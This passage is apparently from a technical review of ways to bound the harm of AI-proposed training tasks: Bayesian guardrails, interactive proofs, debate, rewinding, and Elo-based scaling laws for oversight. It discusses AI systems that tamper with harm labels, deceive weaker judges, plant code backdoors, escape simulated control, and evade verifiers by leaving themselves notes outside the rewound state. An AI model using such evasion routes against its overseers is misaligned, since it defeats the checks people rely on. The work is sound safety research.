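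Since δ covers the whole run, the developer doesn't have to divide it among the rounds, but the risks of the accepted actions still add up. If the guardrail accepts N actions, each with a limit of at most r on its probability of harm, the probability of any harm is at most δ + Nr. For 1,000 actions and δ = 0.05, a threshold of r = 0.001 gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative, while r = 0.00001 gives a bound of 6%.

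### The true theory's prior

The first bound in the table is 0.6, with a prior of 0.1 for the true theory. With a prior of 0.05 it would be 1.2, and with one in a million it would be 60,000. Any bound above 1 is uninformative. More data helps, but even if the posterior of the true theory reaches 1, the bound is still 1/(δ × prior) times the true harm probability, or 200 times in the example. To pass a threshold of 1%, an action's true harm probability would then have to be below 0.005%.

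The sharper version avoids this multiplication, but α has to shrink with the prior, so the guardrail must include less and less plausible theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI", uses a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state a theory. If each bit halves the prior, a 100-bit theory has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. But 100 bits is about 12 characters of text, and a theory that covers everything relevant to harm would surely be longer.

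Nobody knows the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true, so a developer who chooses α is assuming that this prior is above α/δ.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes/no features, and a hidden list determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, with random noise added to every payout. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, so the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories. It tends to choose arms it expects to pay well. If a payout exceeds a threshold, set near the expected average reward of the best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Arms with higher average rewards are therefore more likely to cause an explosion.

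The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps and compared guardrails that blocked an action when its estimated harm probability exceeded a threshold:

- A guardrail that knew the true theory had almost no explosions at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1 it had many, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause an explosion 93% of the time.
- A guardrail that used the average prediction had no explosions at low thresholds but frequent ones at higher thresholds, and it generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
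- The sharper bound rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, which led to many explosions. When α was near 0, it blocked almost everything and earned little. In between, it performed much like the average.
- The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the sharper bound with a low α, although its assumptions were false here.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem requires α to be below δ/1,024, or about 0.00005 for δ = 0.05. If α is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing at any confidence level. The guarantee therefore covers only very small values of α, where the guardrail was most cautious, and not the intermediate values that allowed a useful amount of activity.

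In a further test, the agent chose arms at random. For larger values of α, the estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this high rate came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an underestimate.

### Applying the bound to a training task

Suppose the action is to train on one proposed task, with H = 1 if the task is harmful. The observations could include earlier tasks, an overseer's labels and measurements of the model after training. If every theory classifies the task as either definitely harmful or definitely harmless, the guardrail using the sharper bound rejects the task if even one plausible theory classifies it as harmful.

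The bound holds for all tasks at once, so the developer doesn't need to limit how far the proposer departs from a reference distribution. A proposer cannot defeat an exact calculation by searching for tasks whose risk the guardrail underestimates. But the theories have to account for the proposer, because if it chooses a task knowing that it is dangerous, and for that reason, the task is riskier than its text alone suggests.

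H can also depend on the history. A developer could define harm as the model's rate of safe replies falling below some level. This definition would cover the decline that Shao and colleagues measured after training on harmless exercises.

The true theory must be among the candidates. A weak verifier's blind spot corresponds to a missing theory. If no candidate can detect that a text function disguises malware, even the most cautious one may rate the task harmless. A missing theory can also prevent the posterior from settling. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, someone tosses a fair coin, but the only candidates with any prior weight are a coin biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one and in the other. If only one of them predicted harm, a guardrail would keep changing its verdict.

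*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum post, argues that checking whether the candidates include an adequate theory of the world is the same problem as ensuring safety. This is too strong for narrow settings such as the bandit, whose 1,024 theories cover every case by construction. The objection is hard to answer for open-ended tasks. A developer could include every computable theory, but the true one would then have a tiny prior and nobody could compute the posterior.

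A theory that errs on the side of caution can sometimes replace the true one. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an agent that deceives only if it believes the probability of being caught is below a critical level. If every probability its world model allows is above that level, the agent never deceives, even if all those probabilities are wrong. Similarly, the harm bound holds without the true theory if some plausible candidate always predicts at least as much harm. However, the guardrail then also blocks more harmless tasks.

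The posterior must also be usable, but calculating it exactly is infeasible for realistic sets of theories, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate it. They also need an efficient search for the most cautious plausible theory, bounds that work with partial explanations, and a way to turn a written description of harm into a variable that can be assigned probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that researchers have so far tried these approximation methods only on short theories about specific domains. Approximation brings back the problem the exact bound avoids, because a proposer could learn to exploit the network's errors.

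Finally, the data must be informative about harm. Checking whether programs run in a Python interpreter, for example, doesn't help distinguish a theory under which a task is harmful from one under which it is harmless. Without informative data, the bound stays valid but doesn't get tighter.

The guardrail can still be too cautious when labels are accurate. A theory that every task is harmless until the thousandth, which is harmful whatever it contains, fits the first 999 harmless tasks as well as the true theory does. If this theory has a prior of 0.001 and the true theory has a prior of 0.1, its posterior is still about 0.01 after the data have ruled out all other rivals. With α = 0.004, the guardrail would reject the thousandth task. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit such overcaution as an open problem.

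### Tampering with the record of harm

A system learns about harm from a record, which may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which H = 1 when harm occurs with one in which H = 1 when someone records harm. While the record is accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays the same. Once the record becomes inaccurate, new observations fit the second theory better, so more data will on average shift posterior probability toward the wrong definition of harm.

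If α is small enough, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. In a self-play system, such an attempt might be a task whose solution changes the labels on earlier tasks. The guarantee covers only the first instance of tampering, because the theory about actual harm may drop out of the set after a successful attempt.

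### Mentors and trained predictors

To reduce overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggested a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, developed this idea for an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior allows rewards as low as −L. Once the agent expects high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and might lose a lot. When the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

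Suppose a program of K bits can recognise a harmful event. If L is at least 2^(K + c), where c is a fixed constant, the agent never triggers the event before a mentor does. This guarantee doesn't depend on the prior w of the true environment, which instead affects performance and the number of handovers. The expected number of steps at which the predicted value is low enough for a safety handover is at most

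(L/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/w)

where γ is the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. Reducing w from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles this limit. But each extra bit needed to recognise the harm doubles the required L, and so doubles the limit too.

Ebtekar and Cohen concede that the agent is not computable, that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and that it might build a successor without the same restraint. The mentor must also be safe, and a weak overseer of training tasks may not be. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also relies on a mentor, and proves that an agent can earn high reward even when some mistakes are permanent. It criticises an earlier mentor-based method for requiring a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions.

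The largest effort to build a usable guardrail is the Scientist AI programme at LawZero, Bengio's research organisation. LawZero still describes guardrails as something it expects the system to provide. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that approximates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

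This guardrail uses the average over theories, not the most cautious plausible theory. In the table above, the average chance of harm was 0.57%, although a theory with 1% of the weight predicted 30%. The 2024 bound therefore doesn't apply, and the researchers say their safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the truth.

Their theorem concerns a different risk, that training produces a predictor whose errors work together to cause harm. They group predictors by training loss. If at most a fraction R of the predictors in any group are dangerous before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most C, then

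P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot seriously harms 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the other errors, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration. One shared flaw could cause all the errors at once, as the correlated mistakes of Kohli's AI judges suggest. Nobody can compute C or R directly, and tests could show that R is large but not that it is small. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from a single mistaken prediction, so it doesn't limit the probability of accepting one harmful training task.

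*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions whether such a guardrail can supervise a stronger system, arguing that a weaker filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. It notes that the Scientist AI proposal itself requires a guardrail as intelligent as the system it oversees, and asks why anyone would then use the untrusted system. One answer is that a predictor can assess tasks without being trained to write them. But a guardrail as intelligent as the proposer is not a weak verifier, so a developer with only a weak verifier still lacks a usable bound.

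## Interactive proofs that let a weak verifier check a strong prover

A weak verifier can also question the system it is checking. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how questioning can produce reliable verdicts even when the other party is far more powerful and may lie. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks the prover questions, some of them chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim based on the answers.

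Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define two requirements:

- *Completeness*: for every true claim, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept.
- *Soundness*: for every false claim, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.

The number s is the *soundness error*. If the claim is "this task is harmless", the false acceptance rate f is at most s.

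### A small protocol

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use a check that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. A prover multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and claims that the result is C. With semicolons separating the rows, suppose that

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The last entry of C should be 50. The verifier could repeat the multiplication, but that is slow for large matrices. Instead, it does the following.

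1. After receiving C, it tosses a coin for each column and writes down the results as zeros and ones, say t = (1, 1).
2. It multiplies B by t, which gives (11, 15), and then multiplies A by that result, which gives (41, 93).
3. It multiplies C by t, which gives (41, 94).
4. The two results differ, so it rejects C.

If C were correct, the results would agree for every t. Here they agree only for (0, 0) and (1, 0), which leave out the column with the mistake, so the wrong matrix passes half the time.

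A wrong matrix of any size passes at most half the time. Each wrong entry lies in a column with its own coin toss. If the tosses for all the other columns are held fixed, changing this one changes the gap between the two results in the wrong entry's row, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two outcomes. The soundness error is therefore 1/2.

If the verifier repeats the check k times with new coin tosses and accepts only if C passes every time, the error falls from s to sᵏ. When s is 1/2, ten checks reduce the error to about one in a thousand, and twenty to about one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while twenty checks take at most 60 million.

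Combining several checkers reduces f in the same way only if their errors are independent. In an interactive proof, independence comes from the verifier's coin tosses, so it requires no assumption about the prover. But the prover must commit to its answer before it sees the question. If it knew that t would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass.

### Worst-case and average error

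Soundness bounds the chance of accepting each false claim, whereas a measured error rate is an average over a test set. A verifier that always recomputes the same 99 of the 100 rows of C misses a single randomly placed error only 1% of the time, compared with up to 50% for one Freivalds check. But a prover that learns which row the verifier skips can put errors there and pass every time, and repeating the check would not help.

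This difference matters for a system that trains against its verifier. Soundness keeps f(x), the probability of accepting a particular harmful task x, at or below s for every x. Unlike a measured rate, this limit holds under any amount of selection or training. With s = 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, the probability of accepting even one harmful task in a million proposals would be below one in a million by the union bound, even if every proposal were harmful. The impossibility theorems about automatic gates don't rule this out, because these protocols concern computations of limited length.

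Letting one language model question another does not by itself provide such a limit. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted, unchanged, 67% of Sonnet's correct initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 harder questions, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so Youden's index (the first rate minus the second) fell from 0.52 to −0.07. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, Haiku accepted 6% of those answers, or 9% when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. The researchers note that these rates cover only two deceptive strategies.

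### Debate between two provers

Classical interactive proofs cover a wide range of problems. Adi Shamir proved that they can verify any computation whose memory needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. But the verifier needs the whole computation written out as explicit mathematical steps, and nobody can do that for the human judgment needed to decide whether a contract is fair or a task is harmful.

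Researchers treat human judgment as an *oracle*, something that answers questions but whose workings neither the prover nor the verifier can inspect. A database or a laboratory test can also be an oracle. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single prover cannot efficiently prove the results of all computations that use oracles. If a result depends on a million answers all being right, the verifier has to check all of them.

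In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, which avoids this obstacle by adding a second prover. In one common form, debater A breaks its answer into smaller claims, and debater B picks one it considers false. They repeat this with the chosen claim until what remains is simple enough for the judge to check. If every claim has ten parts, six rounds reduce a million judgments to one. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can verify the same class of problems as classical interactive proofs, and their proof still works when the computation uses an oracle.

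The guarantee depends on one debater being honest. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) state in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that an honest prover wins against any opponent if the claim is true, and an honest opponent wins against any prover if it is false. The theorem guarantees nothing if the proposer and critic of a harmful task both argue that it is harmless. Chen and colleagues add that the debaters need equal abilities and the right incentives. Debate gives a model a reason to be honest only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in every setting. If one model plays both sides in self-play, neither side would point out a kind of harm that the model cannot recognise.

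The 2018 theorem also allows debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved versions in which the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take. The verifier needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the computation is. To check a long contract, for example, a person would read only a few sentences. The researchers extended the result to human judgments that vary at random, and formalised that theorem in the proof checker Lean. The proof still requires one debater to argue for the correct answer. It also treats the task as a computation that uses human judgments, and defines correctness by those judgments.

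Breaking an argument into parts can also hide its flaw. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, using prime numbers as an example. Suppose A claims that a large number is prime and divides the claim into parts, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. A quick test can show B that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them can take far more computation. B then knows that one part is false but not which one. If there are 1,000 parts, a random guess has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the false one.

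*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, instead has B estimate the probability that each part is true. A then chooses a part whose estimate it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part until the judge can check what remains. If one part in 1,000 is false and neither side can find it, B can give every part a probability of 99.9%. B's estimates only have to be good enough that A, with similar computing power, can't show how they are wrong. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much.

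### One prover and robust computations

Chen and colleagues remove the second debater by requiring the computation to be *ε-robust*, which means its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so it can't change the record later.
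3. It proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. This step doesn't need the oracle, because the answers are already in the record.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that m random entries miss all the wrong answers is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The protocol uses 2/ε entries, which makes this chance at most 1/e², or about 14%. For ε = 1%, the protocol requires 200 human judgments, and about 1,400 would reduce the chance to one in a million. These numbers don't depend on how many answers the record contains.

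The fingerprint protects only against provers with limited computing power, since an unlimited one could break the cryptography. Another version is sound against unlimited provers, but the verifier does more work.

The guarantee requires a robust task instead of an honest opponent, so it depends on whether real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues find this assumption natural because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

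Asking several people the same question does not make a verdict of harmlessness robust. Suppose a program is harmless only if each of its 10,000 lines is harmless. If one person judges each line, a single wrong answer can reverse the verdict. If ten people judge each line, five or six wrong answers about one line can still reverse it, and those are only about one in 20,000 of all the answers. This also takes 100,000 judgments, ten times as many. To make the verdict robust, someone would have to design the questions so that one harmful line changed many of the answers.

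Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that doesn't require robustness but only works if a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a single question at a random point almost certainly exposes a false record. A standard mathematical extension can give a database this form. But the verifier's question may then fall at a point with no real entry, and it is hard to see how a person could answer it.

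### Rewinding the prover

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the fact that an AI prover may run on the verifier's own machine. The verifier can then save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another question, so the model answers the second question with no memory of the first.

Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint. Without either one, a prover could learn which entries the verifier wants and choose each answer to fit the earlier ones. With rewinding, each answer can depend only on the saved state and the current question, as if the prover had written down the whole record in advance. The protocol is therefore sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage partly because recent AI discoveries have put cryptographic assumptions under more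 scrutiny.

A false claim passes one run with probability at most 1/3. The verifier resets the prover before each new run, so the chance that a false claim passes all R runs is at most 3⁻ᴿ, which is below one in a trillion for 26 runs. Like the protocol by Chen and colleagues, this one relies on robustness instead of an honest opponent. The verifier must also process a description of the computation once in advance, unless the computation has a simple repeating structure.

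The researchers measured the protocol's running time using pictures of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of a picture at a time and named the right digit for 59.4% of such views. The computation queried the oracle on many random views and checked whether more than half of them supported a given digit. They ran the protocol on 50 pictures at a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The times in the table are multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

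| Oracle questions in the computation | Questions the verifier asks | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46× | 117× |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17× | 61× |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12× | 59× |

The number of questions stays almost constant because it depends on ε, which was about 0.3 at every size. The verifier saves time only on very large computations because the oracle's answers were stored in a table and took almost no time to look up. With a slow oracle, such as a person or a large model, the verifier would save time on much smaller computations, and the prover's roughly 60-fold overhead would also shrink.

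The experiment shows what resources the protocol uses, but not that the protocol is needed for this task. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could estimate the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. They also selected pictures for which the computation was robust, and the reported runs all used honest provers, so the evidence for soundness comes from the proof rather than the experiment.

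In a second experiment without an oracle, they adapted Flock, a fast proof system for checking batches of a standard cryptographic function. Replacing its cryptographic commitments with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Part of the gain came from using a lower security level, which is enough because a cheating prover gets only one attempt per run.

Soundness fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier does not rewind. An agent that can write to a file, a shared log or a website could leave itself a note about earlier questions. The researchers also do not count the work of saving and restoring the model, although restoring a large model means copying its state each time.

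### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues rely on a trusted party to answer questions put to the oracle, instead of on an honest opponent. The oracle digitally signs every answer, and nobody can forge a signature without the oracle's secret key. The prover collects signed answers while it runs the computation. It then gives the verifier a short proof that it holds a complete record, that every signature is valid, and that the answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier can check this proof without consulting the oracle.

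This works for every computation that uses an oracle, even when one answer can reverse the result. It could therefore handle a program that is harmless only if every line is harmless. The soundness guarantee covers provers with limited computing power. It also requires the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key private.

However, signatures do not reduce the number of judgments. In the protocols that use spot checks, a model could predict most human answers, and people would have to answer only the questions the verifier selects. With signed answers, somebody has to answer every question in the record and sign each answer. Trusted hardware could do this for a database or an AI model, but a person who had to make and sign a million judgments would save no work.

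Chiesa and colleagues designed the method mainly for privacy. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the verifier learns only that a claim is true. This could help an outside auditor check a task whose text is secret or dangerous. The researchers proved that, without signatures, zero-knowledge proofs are impossible for some computations that use oracles, even if the verifier can run for longer than the computation takes.

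In a simplified version of the argument, a company claims to have a molecule that passes every test. A dishonest company could pick any molecule and send the same messages it would send if that molecule had passed. The verifier can tell the two cases apart only by testing the molecule, so it has to know the secret structure. The same argument applies to debate when only one debater knows the secret. If both know it, a dishonest debater can reveal it.

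### When the person checking makes mistakes

In these protocols the verifier follows its instructions perfectly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who may misread a record or make a slip in arithmetic. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person performs correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does perform it correctly. A false claim is certain to fail only if the person does the check correctly and the check exposes the problem. The probability that it passes is therefore at most

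q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

This assumes the worst case, in which every check the person gets wrong lets the false claim pass. After n checks, the bound is q̄ⁿ.

Mistakes can also cause the verifier to reject a true claim, because it rejects any claim that fails one check. If the prover gives an adequate answer with probability at least a′ each time, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (a′c)ⁿ. The table applies both formulas to the Freivalds check, with q = 1/2 and a prover that always answers adequately.

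| Chance that the person does a check correctly, c | Bound for one check, q̄ | Checks needed for an error of one in a million | Guaranteed chance that a true claim passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 20 | 100% |
| 99% | 0.505 | 21 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.55 | 24 | 8% |

Human error therefore reduces soundness only a little here, because a few more checks make up for it. The larger problem is that the verifier may reject most true claims. In a filter for harmful tasks, the false acceptance rate f would stay tiny, but the true acceptance rate could fall to 8%.

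Zhang and colleagues prove the limit on false acceptance with Ville's inequality, which also supports the cautious Bayesian bound. Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/q̄, and the person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. The probability that a false claim ever reaches that score is at most δ. The rounds don't have to be independent, but q and c must be valid after every possible conversation.

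This is a demanding condition for c. A prover might give accurate answers in a form that makes human checkers more likely to make mistakes, so their average success rate is not evidence for c. If a person cannot recognise some kind of problem at all, c is zero for the checks that should reveal it, so q̄ = 1 and repetition does not help.

The number of checks needed also depends on how much of a claim each one covers. In another example, a language model proposes a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one requirement at random each time. If the schedule violates only one, a correct check finds the violation 1% of the time. With c = 0.9, reducing the error to 5% takes 332 passed checks, or 1,663 if only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the conversation. Checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, would show whether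 the schedule meets them all.

Several small checks can still be better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare five Freivalds checks on 20-by-20 matrices with multiplying the matrices directly, given the same total effort. Their targets are to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. The five checks achieve 3.3% and 91%. The direct method would be exact if nobody made mistakes, but its bound on accepting a wrong product is 6.2%, because the larger job gives more chances for error. These figures depend on assumed levels of mental effort, and if the direct method were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet both targets too. The study had no human participants, so nobody has yet measured c for such checks.

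### Proving that a task is harmless

To prove that a proposed task is harmless, a developer would need a procedure that breaks the question into smaller ones, people or another oracle to answer them, and a rule that turns the answers into a verdict. An interactive proof limits only the probability that a prover gets away with misreporting that verdict. If the procedure itself judges a fraction b of the proposer's harmful tasks to be harmless, the false acceptance rate is at most

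b + (1 − b)s

Repetition makes s as small as the developer likes but leaves b unchanged. Using several checkers that share a blind spot has the same limit. A proposer can also raise b during training by writing more of the tasks that the procedure misjudges, so the guarantee against selection covers only the term in s.

One reason b could be above zero is that the questions may not capture the harm. If a procedure asked only whether a function opens files, contacts a network or uses a forbidden module, a sound protocol would confirm the verdict "harmless" for the function that disguises malware. A procedure that examines tasks one at a time would also miss harm from a whole training run, such as the decline in safety that Shao and colleagues measured.

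The people who answer the questions may also share a blind spot, and asking more people would not correct it. The theorems about oracles assume that the oracle's answers are correct, so wrong answers caused by the blind spot do not count as errors.

Zhang and colleagues restrict their guarantees to claims that are definitely true or false. They exclude contested judgments and claims about how a program behaves on every input, and a verdict on harm can involve both. They also warn that checking a formal version of a claim doesn't show that the formal version matches the original.

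Chen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of their model, which is that the verifier already knows which computation it wants done and is "just too weak to perform the computation by himself". They leave open whether any protocol could work for a verifier that has no description of the computation, as when people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do. A developer screening tasks that an AI system sets itself is in that position until someone can write down a procedure for recognising harm.

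## How oversight success falls as the capability gap grows

Without a procedure for recognising harm, a person or a weaker model has to judge a stronger system's work directly. Experiments on this treat the supervisor as a source of errors. The supervisor's error rate depends on how far the system's capability exceeds its own.

### Early designs

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, an experiment in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts then check the result. Bowman and colleagues tried a version in 2022, using questions whose answers they already knew. People who questioned an unreliable language model answered more accurately than the model alone or people without it.

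Burns and colleagues (2023) studied training instead of conversation. They fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, errors included, and the strong models often became more accurate than the labels. GPT-4, trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor, came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but this required an extra training term that reinforced the model's confidence in its own answers. A strong model can therefore avoid learning some of its supervisor's mistakes, but a developer can't tell in advance which ones.

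In 2023 and 2024, several groups compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that researchers assign and that is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges and also let the adviser choose its own answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that both they and Kenton's group found consultancy hard to beat reliably when the adviser chooses its answer. If an adviser is usually right, a judge who agrees with it will usually be right too.

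### Ratings for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of the gap itself. They had language models play games in which a *Guard* tries to stop a *Houdini*, typically the more capable model, from getting away with something. They summarised the results with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

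P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

H and G are the Houdini's and the Guard's ratings in that game. Equal ratings give each side an even chance. Every 400 points in the Houdini's favour multiplies the odds of a Guard failure by 10.

The same formula can illustrate what happens when a verifier stays fixed while a proposer trains. As a hypothetical example, suppose the proposer "wins" when it gets a harmful task accepted, and the false acceptance rate f starts at 1%. If training raises the proposer's rating at this by 400 points, f rises to about 9%. After an 800-point gain, f is about 50%.

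Engels and colleagues then related each model's skill in a game to its general capability. For general capability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. They expected skill to follow a curve with three parts:

- Below some level of capability, a model can't play the game at all, and its rating stays flat.
- Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line. The slope is the number of points of skill gained for each point of general capability.
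- Once a model plays perfectly, the rating is flat again.

One test of the curve used a simple game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always stops at 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so a model that has found this strategy gains nothing from being smarter. The ratings followed the expected pattern, though some weaker models deviated from it.

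### Success in four games

The main experiments used fourteen models and four games. In three of the games, the Guard's rating rose faster with capability than the Houdini's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Houdini's rating as capability grows | Guard's rating as capability grows | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two debaters argue for opposite ones | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
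| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer in a group of six players | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program that passes its tests | Rises | Rises slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

The figures in the last column are for a developer who uses the best possible number of intermediate overseers. Even so, success is far below the standards that Engels and colleagues cite for other dangerous technologies. US policy for nuclear reactors, for example, is to keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

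Debate has the highest figure, but 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. It is encouraging that more capable debaters didn't mislead judges more often, probably because they also argued better for the true answer. This result is from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and two other datasets gave similar results. On a fourth, BoolQ, more capable judges did no better either.

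The 400-point figures are all extrapolations. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a general rating of 1103 and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, had 1377, so the widest gap in the experiments was 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not succeed significantly more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards. The 10.0% estimate therefore depends on the fitted lines continuing well beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also assume that no model's skill levels off.

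Backdoor Code is the game closest to a filter for harmful tasks. The Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output on one input the Houdini chooses. A Guard then inspects the code five times and decides by majority vote. More capable Houdinis won more often only because they produced more working backdoors. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to get past a Guard than one from a weak model. In task-filter terms, the harmful proposal rate p rose with capability, but the rate f at which harmful proposals pass the filter did not.

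This game also leaves out the true acceptance rate a. The paper describes no unaltered programs among those the Guard inspects, so a Guard that flagged everything would win every time but be useless as a filter.

The Wargames result may depend on the referee, a third model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) that narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped. The referee tended to reuse details. In 12% of the transcripts, the person the AI was trying to manipulate was a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, a character from a chatbot site. Engels and colleagues suggest that stronger Houdinis won no more often because all the models used similar strategies. They also point out that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

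### Nested oversight

A developer might try to handle a large capability gap in several smaller steps. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but all of them have to succeed.

Suppose that skill rises one for one with general capability in both roles, and that a Guard is A points better at the game than an equally capable Houdini. If n equal steps cover a total gap of D points, then

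P(all steps succeed) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

The next table applies this formula to a 400-point gap with three hypothetical values of A. None of its figures are measurements from the four games.

| Guard's advantage, A | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 36% | 41% | 33% |
| 600 | 76% | 83% | 80% |

Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best when the Guard has no advantage. Such a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini half the time, and every step in the chain is harder than that, so two steps can't succeed more than a quarter of the time. With an advantage of 300 points, one intermediate overseer helps a little and three make things worse. For very large advantages, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the capability gap in points. For a gap of 400 points,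 this is about 2.3.

Nested oversight can help much more over larger gaps. With a gap of 1,500 points and an advantage of 1,000, oversight succeeds 5% of the time with one step and 93% of the time with eight. But an advantage of 1,000 points means the Guard loses to an equally capable Houdini only about once in 317 games. The method can therefore extend oversight to stronger systems only if oversight between equals is already very reliable.

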